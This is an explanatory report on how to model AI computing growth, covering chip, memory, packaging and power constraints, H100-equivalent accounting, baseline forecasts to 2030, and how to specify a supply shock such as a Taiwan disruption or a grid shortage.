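# Power limits, chip shortages and a Taiwan disruption in scenarios of AI computing growth

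## What AI computing power depends on, and what a branch point is

Compute is the computing power available for training and running AI models. It comes from specialised processors called AI chips, which companies buy by the million, install in data centres and connect to the electricity grid. Compute can grow only as fast as people can build chip factories, memory production lines, data centres and power supplies. Most scenarios of AI's future assume that compute keeps growing fast. That assumption could turn out wrong if there is too little electricity, if there are too few wafers, memory chips or packaging lines, or if a quarantine, blockade or war stops chipmaking in Taiwan.

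Scenario writers represent such a possibility with a branch point, an event or condition at which a set of scenarios splits into different futures. In one future, compute follows the baseline, the path it takes if no shock occurs. In another, it drops below that path, and the writer has to say how far and for how long. Both depend largely on where in the supply chain the shock occurs, because companies can expand some steps within a year but need several years for others.

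### From wafer to working data centre

Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD in the United States and Huawei in China do most AI chip design. Designing a cutting-edge chip takes a year or longer, according to *How AI Chips Are Made*, an explainer from the think tank IAPS. The four US companies all send their designs to one manufacturer, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). US export controls have pushed Huawei into a separate manufacturing chain.

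TSMC's factories, or fabs, start with a wafer, a thin disc of very pure silicon, usually 300 mm across. The fab coats the wafer with a light-sensitive film, projects a circuit pattern onto it, etches the pattern and repeats this for each layer. The finest layers need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the machines for this, which weigh about 165 tons each. ASML (2026) put its capacity for the year at around 65 standard machines and planned to increase it by 30% for 2027, to about 85. *ASML posts record sales and warns it can't keep up with AI* (Euronews, 2026) reported in October that some customers will still have to wait in 2027 and 2028. A chipmaker that wants a new fab therefore has to wait for machines as well as construct the building.

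The finished wafer holds many logic dies, the small rectangles of circuitry that do a chip's calculations. Making them on the most advanced production lines is called leading-edge fabrication, and TSMC has roughly 90% of it, mostly in Taiwan. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in April 2026 that a fab takes two to three years to build and one to two more to reach mass production, according to Focus Taiwan and SemiWiki. New capacity therefore takes three to five years in all. *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, estimates two to four years for construction, sometimes longer, and attributes much of the delay to clean rooms, where even a speck of dust is a hazard. The amount that a few cautious companies invested several years ago therefore limits how many chips anyone can buy today.

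Announced opening dates can imply much shorter lead times than Wei's rule. In April 2026 TSMC said that a new fab in Tainan, southern Taiwan, would start volume production in the first half of 2027, according to TechSoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings* (2026). The company had presumably been working on the site long before it told investors, so lead time in a scenario is better counted from groundbreaking than from the announcement. The second half of the rule is easier to see in Arizona. By October 2026 TSMC had finished the building for its second fab there and was installing machines, but it expects volume production only in the third quarter of 2027, according to 张's account of the October earnings call, *台积电法说会* (2026). The same account lists 13 fabrication and packaging plants that TSMC will build in Taiwan over the next few years, against five or six abroad, so roughly seven in ten of the new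 plants will be exposed to a Taiwan disruption.

A logic die needs memory to supply it with data. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacked chips of ordinary working memory (DRAM), mounted beside the processor so that data reaches it quickly. Three companies make nearly all of it: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron, an American firm that makes much of its DRAM in Taiwan and Japan. HBM is now the most expensive part of an AI chip. Manufacturers can switch existing DRAM lines to HBM, but CNAS points out that a gigabyte of HBM uses three to four times as many wafers as a gigabyte of standard DRAM, so switching sharply reduces the supply of DRAM for phones and laptops. Increasing HBM output further requires new memory fabs, which also take years to build.

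Advanced packaging joins the logic die to the HBM stacks. In TSMC's method, CoWoS (Chip-on-Wafer-on-Substrate), they sit side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon wiring. *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, explains that conventional packaging cannot fit enough connections between processor and memory. TSMC has expanded packaging much faster than anyone has expanded leading-edge fabrication. It does not publish its packaging capacity, but the trade estimates that Epoch AI uses put it at 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 and 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025, nearly a fivefold rise.

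Packaged chips then go into servers. Nvidia's most common product is now a rack of 72 processors with its own networking and cooling, which either specialist manufacturers or the large cloud companies assemble (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025, *AI Chip Sales Documentation*). Taiwanese contract manufacturers such as Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron do much of this work, at plants in Taiwan, Mexico and the United States. Assembly needs no clean room or lithography machine, so it should be the easiest part of the supply chain to rebuild elsewhere, though good public figures on how long that takes are hard to find.

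The last requirement is electricity. One AI chip at full load draws around 1,000 watts, about as much as a microwave oven, and a data centre draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips once cooling, networking and other equipment are included. A million such chips therefore need about two gigawatts, the output of two large nuclear reactors. Before the chips can run, the developer has to get a connection from the local utility and buy large transformers to step the voltage down. *The bottleneck is never where the hype says it is*, from the industry newsletter Supply Side AI, puts the wait for those transformers at two to four years and reports that queues for a grid connection in Texas, Virginia and the Pacific Northwest also last years. These figures are reliable only to an order of magnitude.

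All these inputs go into each working chip in fixed proportions, and that has an awkward consequence for anyone sizing a shock. Output equals the smallest of the inputs:

chips per year = min(chips the logic supply allows, chips the HBM supply allows, chips the packaging supply allows)

Suppose there are enough logic dies for 10 million chips, enough high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for 8 million and enough packaging capacity for 9 million. The industry can make only 8 million chips. HBM is the binding constraint, the input in shortest supply, and it alone limits how much compute companies can add. If an accident destroys a tenth of packaging capacity, there is still enough for 8.1 million chips, so output doesn't fall. Losing a tenth of the HBM would cut output by 800,000 chips. The effect of a shock therefore depends on which input was already short. Between 2024 and 2026, the shortage moved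 from packaging to memory and then towards wafers.

The formula is a simplification because companies hold stocks of components and plan ahead. CNAS notes that a firm that expects to run out of power orders fewer chips, which then discourages chipmakers from expanding. A power shortage in one year can therefore lead to a chip shortage a few years later.

### Measuring compute: H100e, stock and flow

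Chips differ so much in performance that counting them is misleading. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent (H100e), the processing performance of one Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the main public database on the subject, calculates H100e by multiplying the number of chips by the ratio of each chip's peak 8-bit operations per second to the H100's. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million TPUv7s equal about 2.3 million H100e. Amazon's Trainium2 is less powerful than an H100, so one million H100e requires about 1.5 million Trainium2s.

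H100e is based on chip specifications, but chips in use often fall short of them or are limited by something else, such as memory speed, so the unit can differ greatly from usable capacity. Epoch AI's *AI chips* lists an estimate that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year in which 8-bit compute grew 2.6 times. H100e is the best measure available for comparing who has how much hardware, but only a rough guide for scenarios about how many AI agents are at work.

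What follows relies mainly on two quantities measured in this unit. The installed stock is all the AI chips that makers have delivered and that still work. The new flow is the compute that new chips add in a given period. The stock at the end of a year is the stock at the start, plus the new flow, minus the chips that owners retire. Epoch AI leaves out retirements, reasoning that the last two years of shipments would make up most of the stock even if no chip ever wore out. It also counts chips on delivery, though some then wait months for a place in a data centre. At the start of 2026 the running total was above 15 million H100e, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, and those chips would draw over 10 gigawatts before overheads.

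In a fast-growing industry, a year's deliveries are large compared with the existing stock. Epoch AI estimates that the global stock of AI computing power tripled during 2025. By that estimate, deliveries that year were twice the stock at the start of the year, and if they had halted for all of 2025, the world would have ended the year with a third of the computing power it actually had. In an industry whose stock grows slowly, such as shipping or housing, losing a year of production would barely change the total.

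### Slow limits and sudden halts

A slow limit, such as a shortage of electrical transformers, reduces growth in compute because companies keep adding chips, but fewer than they would have. After a sudden halt, such as one caused by a blockade of Taiwan, they add almost none for some time.

In a hypothetical example, the world starts with a stock of 10 million H100e and adds 10 million more in the first year. This annual flow then doubles every year, and nothing is retired. In one case, a slow limit holds the flow at 20 million a year from year 3. In another, a halt stops all production in year 3, and production then resumes one year behind its original path.

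| Year | Baseline: flow | Baseline: stock at year's end | Slow limit: flow | Slow limit: stock | One-year halt: flow | One-year halt: stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 20 | 10 | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| 2 | 20 | 40 | 20 | 40 | 20 | 40 |
| 3 | 40 | 80 | 20 | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| 4 | 80 | 160 | 20 | 80 | 40 | 80 |
| 5 | 160 | 320 | 20 | 100 | 80 | 160 |

(Millions of H100e.)

The halt looks far worse in year 3, but the two scenarios have the same amount of compute by the end of year 4, and the one with the slow limit is well behind by year 5. A clean halt delays growth by a year, while the shortfall from a lasting limit grows every year the limit remains. Much of this depends on the generous assumption that the factories survive the halt intact and restart at full speed. If a war destroys them, a slow limit would follow the halt, since replacements would take the three to five years that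 Wei describes.

Chip deliveries can continue for months after production stops in Taiwan. Epoch AI estimates that a chip's logic dies are fabricated about 16 weeks before shipment and that the chip is packaged about eight weeks before. If the fabs stop but packaging and transport continue, finished chips keep arriving for about four months. If packaging stops too, they keep arriving for about two. If nothing can leave the island, deliveries from it end that day, even if finished chips are in storage there.

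Slow limits and sudden halts also differ in how much time they leave to adapt. Under a slow limit, prices rise and companies adjust. For years, AI firms got more wafers by outbidding smartphone makers for places on TSMC's production lines, and a data centre developer who cannot get a grid connection can look for another site or build a gas plant. A six-month halt would end before anyone could finish a replacement fab. It is therefore useful to compare the length of a shock with the time needed to replace the lost supply.

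### What a usable branch point has to state

"China blockades Taiwan and AI progress slows" is not a usable branch point, because nobody could calculate anything from it or find out later that it was wrong. A usable branch point specifies six things.

- **Event.** What physically happens, in terms definite enough for an outsider to tell whether it has happened. For a slow limit this will be a condition, such as the first year in which new data centres ask for more power than utilities can connect.
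- **Start date.** The same halt costs more the later it comes, because the flow it interrupts has grown. In the table, a lost year 3 means 40 million H100e that never arrive on time, and a lost year 5 means 160 million.
- **Size.** The share of the new flow that disappears, after checking which input was binding. The share of factories or power lines out of action is a different number.
- **Duration.** The time until the flow is back at its earlier level. This is longer than the event itself, since factories need time to restart.
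- **Who is hit.** A halt at TSMC cuts off Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD together and largely spares Huawei, which accounted for about 6% of AI chips in 2025 according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). It leaves the chips already in data centres running, and most of those are in the United States.
- **Probability.** The chance of the event, with the period it refers to. A 3% chance per year and a 3% chance by 2035 are very different claims.

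With all six specified, the loss of compute can be calculated. In one hypothetical case, a quarantine, meaning Chinese coast-guard or customs control of Taiwan's shipping, begins in January 2028 and cuts the world's flow of new compute by 85% for six months. The flow then recovers steadily over the next six months. TSMC's customers bear nearly all of the loss, and the writer gives the event a 2% chance of starting that year. If the baseline flow for 2028 is 40 million H100e, spread evenly, the quarantine removes 17 million. The recovery period removes another 8.5 million, because the flow averages 42.5% below normal during the recovery. The total loss is 25.5 million H100e, nearly two-thirds of the year's baseline flow, and a third of it occurs after the quarantine ends.

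## Setting the baseline: how fast computing power grows without a shock

The amount of computing power a shock removes depends on how much would have been added without it. The hypothetical quarantine of 2028 removes 25.5 million H100e from that year's baseline flow of 40 million, but would remove 76.5 million if the baseline were 120 million. Before calculating the effect of a shock, a writer needs an estimate of today's stock, a growth rate for the flow, and some view of when and why growth will slow.

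### Stock and sales in 2026

The world had about 17 million H100-equivalents (H100e) at the start of 2026. Business Today's *Hidden AI cost* (2026), an article about a Stanford University report, gives the figure as 17.1 million GPUs. The unit is almost certainly H100e, because the article also gives a growth rate of 3.3 times a year, the same rate Epoch AI calculated for total computing capacity since 2022. If the stock tripled during 2025, as Epoch AI estimates, about 11 million of the 17 million were added that year.

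The latest estimate of the flow, Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026), found that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In 2023 it grew roughly sixfold, according to Epoch AI, in a surge led by Nvidia's new H100. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence isn't statistically significant, and the apparent slowdown could reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had booked no sales of its next generation, Rubin, by the quarter that ended in July 2026.

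A single buyer can noticeably change the growth rate. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, attribute part of the recent growth to Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs and doubled its shipments in a single quarter, to 2 million H100e. The trend since 2024 is a safer baseline than the latest quarter. The older figure of 3.3 times a year is a poor guide because it includes the surge of 2023. Over four years, compute would grow 119-fold at 3.3 times a year, compared with 39-fold at 2.5 times a year.

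Multiplying the 11 million H100e added in 2025 by 2.5 gives about 28 million added in 2026, and a total stock of about 45 million at the end of the year. That fits Epoch AI's separate estimate that total compute grew 2.6 times in a year. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026), published in the summer, implies a higher total. It reports that the 60 or so largest AI data centres represent about 12 million H100e, or 27% of the compute deployed worldwide. That would put the world total at 44 million H100e by July, compared with about 28 million from the calculation above. Liang's 12 million includes sites still under construction, which may explain the gap.

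All these figures are estimates, since chip companies rarely publish how many chips they sell. For Nvidia, which accounts for over 60% of total compute, Epoch AI divides the company's revenue from data-centre computing by chip prices and uses comments from its earnings reports to split the result between models. That revenue rose from $11.3 billion in the fiscal year to January 2023 to $38.9 billion the following year and $102.3 billion the year after, so revenue growth also slowed, from 3.4 to 2.6 times a year. Nvidia's and Broadcom's fiscal quarters don't match calendar quarters, so Epoch AI spreads sales evenly over each period, which makes the timing of new chips less precise. The growth rate is more reliable than the estimated stock of computing power, because getting Nvidia's prices wrong by the same proportion every year would distort the stock but not its growth rate.

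The International Energy Agency provides a check that doesn't depend on sales data. It tracks construction by satellite, and its *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reports that data centres designed specifically for AI more than tripled in capacity in 18 months, which is growth of at least 2.1 times a year. Operators usually state capacity in units of power, which grows more slowly than compute, so the two estimates agree fairly well.

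### Gigawatts or H100e

Forecasts that go beyond 2027 are mostly expressed in gigawatts of power needed by AI data centres. The Stanford report puts the stock of AI computing power at 17.1 million H100 equivalents (H100e) and 29.6 GW, or about 1.7 kilowatts per H100e. That matches the peak power demand of a single H100, including overheads.

The choice of unit matters most for China. According to Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* (2026), a supplement to a scenario about Europe's place in AI, China holds 11.5% of the world's AI compute in gigawatts but only about 5% in H100e. These shares imply that China's chips need about two and a half times as much power per H100e as everyone else's. Europe 2031 uses gigawatts because policymakers plan grids in gigawatts, and because Europe and the United States buy the same hardware, so the unit doesn't distort comparisons between them. But in a scenario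 about who leads after a Taiwan disruption, China's share would look more than twice as large in gigawatts as in H100e. H100e is therefore the better unit for nearly everything except the electricity branch.

Even in H100e, China's share depends on whether compute is counted by location or by owner. Epoch AI's customs records suggest that about 10% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in China, including chips China made itself. The 5% figure is the share that Chinese customers own.

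Growth rates also need converting between H100e and gigawatts. In a 2024 study, Epoch AI found that the energy efficiency of chips used for AI training had grown about 1.28-fold a year since 2010. If that continues, a flow that grows 2.5-fold a year in H100e grows only about twofold in gigawatts. A writer also has to check whether a gigawatt figure includes overheads, which roughly double it.

### Forecasts to 2030 and 2031

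The best-known forecast accompanied *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. In *Compute Forecast*, Dean (2025) expected the world's stock of AI computing power to grow from 10 million H100e in March 2025 to 100 million by the end of 2027, or about 2.25 times a year. This rate combined two expected yearly gains: chips would do 1.35 times as much work for the same area of silicon, and manufacturers would produce 1.65 times as much of that area. To get the second figure, Dean assumed that packaging and HBM capacity would each double every year, then divided by 1.2 because each generation is harder to make.

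Dean's forecasts of the totals have been close so far. Dean forecast 18 million H100e for the end of 2025, and the Stanford report gives 17.1 million. For the end of 2026, Dean forecast 40 million, and the current trend points to about 45 million. The power forecast of 15 GW for the end of 2025 was much too low, at about half the Stanford figure. Dean assumed 750 watts per H100e, but the real average is more than twice that.

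Dean was also wrong about which input would run short. AI chips took at most 3% of TSMC's most advanced lines in 2023, and some of those lines were running at 70% of capacity, so Dean thought it very unlikely that wafers would limit AI chips before 2028. But TSMC's 3-nanometre lines were full by late 2025. Even a forecast that gets the total right can be wrong about the cause, which matters just as much to a writer who wants to add a shock.

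The forecast in Dean's supplement ends at 62 GW at the end of 2027. The AI Futures Project's spreadsheet reaches 435 GW by 2030, according to Europe 2031. To get there, power would have to keep growing by a factor of 1.9 a year for three more years, about as fast as Dean expected it to grow up to 2027. But Dean wrote that wafers would slow growth in chip production to a factor of about 1.25 a year after 2027. If new chips added 33 GW in 2027, as Dean forecast, and that number then grew by a quarter each year, the total in 2030 would be about 220 GW. The spreadsheet seems to be based on a much milder slowdown than the one in Dean's text.

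The AI Futures Project has since lowered its forecast, though the new number is public only second-hand. An earlier draft of the Europe 2031 forecast gives it as 300 GW by 2030, from a scenario that the group would publish soon. The final version, from June 2026, omits the number and mentions only forthcoming work that forecasts somewhat slower growth. The group released a new scenario, *AI 2040*, on 9 July 2026, but its blog archive lists no separate compute forecast between then and early October. *AI 2040* is a recommendation in which the American and Chinese governments deliberately delay superintelligence by ten years, so it would be an odd source for a no-shock path. The 300 GW figure is best treated as provisional unless the scenario's supporting material confirms it.

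Europe 2031 forecasts about 370 GW by 2031, up from roughly 30 GW at the start of 2026. In this forecast, annual growth falls from 3.4 times in the past to 2.2 times now and 1.25 times by 2031, mainly because of a shortage of EUV machines. The draft shows that the 370 GW figure extends the AI Futures Project's 300 GW forecast by a year, using a logistic fit (an S-shaped curve that flattens as it nears a ceiling). Together, the two forecasts therefore provide little more evidence than one would alone.

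Dean's text applies the growth factor of 1.25 to yearly chip production, while Europe 2031 applies it to the whole stock in gigawatts. A stock that grows by a factor of 1.25 in gigawatts would grow by a factor of about 1.6 in H100e if efficiency keeps improving at its past rate.

### The smallest ceiling sets the flow

A forecast based on trends alone doesn't show what would change if one input ran short. For that, a writer needs a ceiling for each input, converted into H100e per year. The rule for chip production extends to everything else that a working chip needs:

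new flow = min(logic ceiling, HBM ceiling, packaging ceiling, power ceiling, money ceiling)

The power ceiling is the new electrical capacity available to AI data centres in a year, divided by the power each H100e needs. If utilities can connect 20 GW and each new H100e needs one kilowatt, the ceiling is 20 million H100e. Chipmakers can deliver more than that, but the excess will stay in storage until there is power for it.

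Supply limits grow at different speeds, so the binding one can change without any shock. Suppose packaging capacity starts at 10 million H100-equivalents (H100e) a year and grows 2.5-fold each year, while wafer capacity starts at 25 million and grows 1.6-fold. Packaging limits production at first, but wafers become the tighter limit after about two years.

| Year | Packaging ceiling | Wafer ceiling | New flow |
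|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 25 | 10 |
| 1 | 25 | 40 | 25 |
| 2 | 63 | 64 | 63 |
| 3 | 156 | 102 | 102 |
| 4 | 391 | 164 | 164 |

(Millions of H100e a year.)

The flow grows 2.5 times a year at first and only 1.6 times later, although nothing has gone wrong. Someone who extrapolated from the first two years would predict 391 million for year 4, more than double the right answer. The date of the switch follows from the starting levels and growth rates:

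years until the switch = ln(25 / 10) / ln(2.5 / 1.6) ≈ 2.1

The same table shows why relaxing one limit may add nothing. Doubling packaging capacity in year 3 leaves the flow at 102 million, because there are no wafers for more chips. Doubling the wafer supply raises the flow by only about half, to 156 million, because packaging then becomes the limit.

### Epoch AI's four ceilings, two years on

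Epoch AI's 2024 study applied this method to a narrower subject, the largest single AI model that anyone could train by 2030. It measured the size of a training run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations required. GPT-4 probably took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and training runs had been growing about fourfold a year. Epoch AI estimated how large a run each of four limits would allow. One limit is the latency wall, which arises because each training step has to wait for the previous one, so adding chips eventually stops making a run faster.

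| Ceiling | Supply by 2030 | Largest training run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power, one campus | 1–5 GW | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power, linked sites across the US | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100e | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens (words or parts of words) | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

The study concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, ten thousand times the size of GPT-4's, would probably be possible by 2030. It expected power to become a constraint first, followed by chip manufacturing. Data and latency limit the size of a single training run but not the number of chips companies can install, so a baseline for total compute can leave them out.

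The power estimate is now the most out of date. Epoch AI started from about 40 GW of data centres of all kinds in the United States and assumed 15% growth a year, to 90 GW by 2030. It subtracted 60 GW for ordinary computing, which left 30 GW for AI. It then assumed that the leading company would have a third of this and use 80% of its share for one training run. That gives 8 GW, a little more than the 6 GW such a run would need.

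By the start of 2026, the world already had 29.6 GW of AI data centres. The United States has 72% of AI compute in Epoch AI's customs data. If it had the same share of data centre capacity, it had about 21 GW, and at recent growth rates it would have passed 30 GW around the middle of 2026, four years early. This calculation is rough because the world total is based on chips delivered, some of which may still lack a power connection, but the gap is too large for that to explain all of it.

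Epoch AI called its figure arguably conservative and noted that cloud companies might shift power from other uses to AI. The sector as a whole has also grown by more than 15% a year. Gartner forecasts that worldwide data-centre power demand will rise 27% in 2026, to 132 GW, according to Tom's Hardware.

The estimate for a single run still looks sound. A later white paper by Epoch AI and EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, put the power demand of the largest runs in 2030 at 4–16 GW, which includes both the 6 GW and 8 GW figures. The predicted order of the constraints, power before chips, was also right, though chips became a constraint within two years of power.

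### How the binding constraint moved

Packaging was the binding constraint in 2023. In CNAS's account, power is the most common limit in 2024 and 2025, and chips are the most common limit from 2026. But a study by Venkat Somala, listed in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, found that packaging and HBM, rather than logic dies, were the bottlenecks in AI chip production in 2025. This is hard to square with CNAS's account, because a packaging shortage should not have mattered if power was holding companies back.

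Both accounts can be right, because some companies are short of power and others are short of chips. Suppose one company has chips for 5 million H100e and power for 3 million, and another has chips for 3 million and power for 5 million. Together they have enough chips and power for 8 million, but they can run only 6 million because power limits the first company and chips limit the second. Microsoft still named energy as its main concern in late 2025, according to CNAS, while OpenAI executives reported in early 2026 that their constraint had moved from power to chips. Firms can narrow the gap by renting capacity to each other, but contracts and construction schedules make this slow. Taking the smaller of the world totals for chips and power therefore slightly overstates the flow.

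There is strong evidence that chips are the bottleneck in 2026. TSMC's 3-nanometre lines went from around 70% utilisation in early 2025 to 100% or more by the end of the year, partly because the company postponed maintenance. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, has said that the bottleneck is wafers, not power. He has an interest in showing investors a full order book, but his customers' behaviour supports his claim. Nvidia and Broadcom reportedly asked TSMC for more capacity and didn't get it. They would be unlikely to have asked if their own customers lacked the power to run more chips.

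For AI compute in 2026, wafers and memory are a better choice of binding constraint than power. Gartner still names power availability as a binding constraint on AI expansion, but its forecast covers all data centres, many of which compete for grid connections without needing scarce AI chips.

In a scenario where a power shortage starts in 2026, the effect would probably be small at first, because chips are scarcer than power. For the same reason, governments that speed up grid connections that year would add little compute, though they would help the companies that are short of power. Either change could matter a great deal by 2029, after new fabs have increased the supply of chips.

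### A working baseline

The evidence supports growth of about 2.5 times a year in the near term and slower growth after that, but it doesn't show how quickly growth will slow. The table compares two simple paths that start from 17 million H100e at the end of 2025 and a flow of 28 million in 2026. In the first, the flow keeps growing 2.5 times a year. In the second, the annual growth factor falls by 0.3 each year, from 2.5 in 2026 to 1.3 in 2030.

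| Year | Constant growth: flow | Constant growth: stock at year's end | Slowing growth: flow | Slowing growth: stock at year's end | Slowing growth: share of stock delivered that year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 28 | 45 | 28 | 45 | 62% |
| 2027 | 70 | 115 | 62 | 107 | 58% |
| 2028 | 175 | 290 | 117 | 224 | 52% |
| 2029 | 438 | 728 | 187 | 411 | 46% |
| 2030 | 1,094 | 1,821 | 243 | 654 | 37% |

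(Millions of H100e. The slowdown is an assumption, chosen for simplicity.)

The two paths barely differ in 2027, so either can serve as the baseline for a shock in that year. By 2030 they differ by almost a factor of three. The slowing path is more plausible. If efficiency keeps improving at its past rate, the AI Futures Project's 300 GW would correspond to about 600 million H100e at the end of 2030, close to the 654 million in the table.

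Constant growth also becomes very expensive. Dean put the cost of owning and running one H100e at $20,000 in 2026 and $15,000 in 2027. If that cost kept falling by a quarter each year, the chips of 2030 would still cost about $7 trillion. The IEA expects the largest technology companies to invest roughly a tenth of that in 2026.

So far, money has not been the tightest limit on growth in computing power. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, estimated that demand for AI output is growing much faster than the capacity to produce it. A baseline that follows chip supply assumes that this continues. If investors lost confidence, the supply of new chips would fall even with every factory intact, so a scenario should treat that case separately from a physical shock.

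The last column gives the share of the year's closing stock that a full one-year halt in deliveries would remove. This share shrinks as growth slows, because each year's chips make up less of the total, though the absolute loss still grows with annual deliveries. Under constant growth of g times a year, the share settles at 1 − 1/g, which is 60% when g is 2.5 and 20% when g is 1.25.

Uncertainty about the ceilings lowers the baseline. Suppose that packaging and wafers each have an even chance of allowing 50 or 150 million H100e, independently of each other. Each allows 100 million on average, but the flow reaches 150 million only if both are high, which happens one time in four. Otherwise it is 50 million, so the average flow is 75 million. Taking the central estimate for every input and then picking the smallest will therefore usually set the baseline too high.

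## Building the electricity branch

The first step in a power branch is to convert gigawatts, the unit utilities plan in, into H100e. This conversion can easily be off by a factor of two.

### From gigawatts to H100e

The power a data centre needs is

site power = number of chips × rated power per chip × overhead

AI chips use about 40% of the power in AI data centres, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. A data centre therefore needs about 1 / 0.4 = 2.5 times as much power as its chips use, somewhat more than the usual rule of thumb of two.

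Operators usually publish a different ratio, power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is the site's total power divided by the power that reaches its computing equipment. The International Energy Agency (IEA) report *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (Spencer and Singh, 2026) gives a PUE of 1.1–1.2 for the best large sites and 1.5–1.7 for older ones. PUE leaves out the networking and ordinary processors inside the server racks, so multiplying a chip's rated power by PUE alone gives about half the site power the chip requires.

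Nvidia's B200, a chip from its current Blackwell generation, is rated at 1,000 watts and performs about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100. Suppose 1 GW of planned power doesn't arrive.

power per chip = 1,000 W × 2.5 = 2.5 kW

chips without power = 1 GW / 2.5 kW = 400,000

lost compute = 400,000 × 2.3 = 920,000 H100e

At 1.1 kW per H100e, each missing gigawatt removes about 0.9 million H100e. The world's installed stock averages 1.7 kW because it includes many older chips, so using that average would underestimate the loss by about a third.

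The conversion also changes each year. Spencer and Singh report that performance per watt in leading AI chips has improved by 30–40% a year, though the gains are gradually slowing. Even at the long-run rate of 28%, a new H100e would need only about 0.41 kW in 2030, so a one-gigawatt shortfall would then mean 2.4 million fewer H100e.

Better efficiency also lets companies add compute without new power. The 17 million H100e installed at the start of 2026 use about 30 GW. If their owners replaced them with chips from 2030, the same 30 GW would run about 72 million H100e. A complete halt in new power would therefore slow the growth of compute but not stop it, as long as new chips kept arriving.

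Forecasts in terawatt-hours have to be converted to gigawatts. A gigawatt of demand that runs all year uses 8.76 TWh. The same conversion can be used to check published figures. For example, CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* estimates that companies could bring over 80 GW of American data centres online by 2030, which could use over 800 TWh a year. But 80 GW running constantly uses only about 700 TWh, so the 80 GW figure probably excludes cooling.

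### How long each part of the power supply takes

"The grid" is often shorthand for several separate obstacles. Someone has to build power plants and the high-voltage lines to carry the electricity. The grid operator has to study how each new site would affect the network, and sites wait in a queue for these studies. The developer needs transformers, permits and neighbours who don't block the project, as well as gas turbines if it wants its own plant.

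The connection queue may be the worst of these in the United States. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* attributes the shortage to slow connections, not to a lack of energy. Developers make the queue longer by applying to several utilities for the same project. According to Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel's *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis* (2025), the utility AEP Ohio had requests for 35 GW in mid-2024, and 68% of this was for projects that didn't control a site. The table also uses the IEA's 2025 report, *Energy and AI*, for transmission lines.

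| Limit | Current lead time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Large gas power plant | About 5 years for the turbine, then about 2 to build the plant | Spencer and Singh; Pandey and colleagues |
| Transmission line | 4–8 years in advanced economies | IEA, *Energy and AI* |
| Grid connection, data centre | As long as 5–10 years in many places | Spencer and Singh |
| Grid connection, US power plant | Median of 55 months, up from under 20 in 2005 | Works in Progress |
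| Transformer | 2–3 years on average | Spencer and Singh |
| Smaller gas turbine | 1–3 years | Pandey and colleagues |
| Gas engine | 15–24 months | Pandey and colleagues |
| Air-pollution permit for on-site gas | A year or more, even in Texas | Pandey and colleagues |

Many of these waits overlap. A developer can order a transformer while waiting in the queue, so the time to power is closer to the longest wait than to the sum of them all. Cutting the transformer wait from three years to two does not bring power sooner to a site that is five years from a grid connection.

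Connection queues are a poor measure of future demand. In Texas, large users, about three-quarters of them data centres, had asked for 63 GW by December 2024. Spencer and Singh report that they had asked for over 230 GW by January 2026, in a state whose record peak demand is 85 GW. Most of those projects will never be built. Approvals are more informative, and Pandey and colleagues found that Texas had approved just over 1 GW in the year to December 2025.

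Local opposition can stop a project as well as delay it, so it has no lead time. Spencer and Singh cite a count of 20 American projects worth $98 billion that opponents blocked or delayed in the second quarter of 2025. An advanced AI data centre costs $40,000–50,000 per kilowatt including its chips, so $98 billion corresponds to roughly 2 GW, or 2 million H100e. Opposition has continued since. Martucci (2026), in *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles*, lists it alongside shortages of skilled workers and equipment, and cites a Goldman Sachs prediction that only 50–60% of planned capacity will come online as planned.

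### Ways round the grid

On-site gas has delivered the most so far. By the end of 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI had installed over 500 MW of turbines near its data centres, many of them rented and small enough to arrive by truck. It brought one 140 MW data centre online in 122 days, according to *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026). OpenAI and Oracle followed, ordering a 2.3 GW gas plant for Texas in October 2025. Pandey and colleagues counted 12 suppliers that each had over 400 MW of orders for American data centres, or at least 4.8 GW in total.

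The IEA reports that satellite images show developers have started clearing land or building at only about a fifth of American on-site gas projects. It estimates that 15–27 GW of on-site gas could power data centres by 2030. A site without a grid connection needs spare generators, because some will be out of service at any time, and the IEA puts this extra capacity at 30–70% of demand. If the 15–27 GW includes these spares, it would support only about 9–21 GW of data centres.

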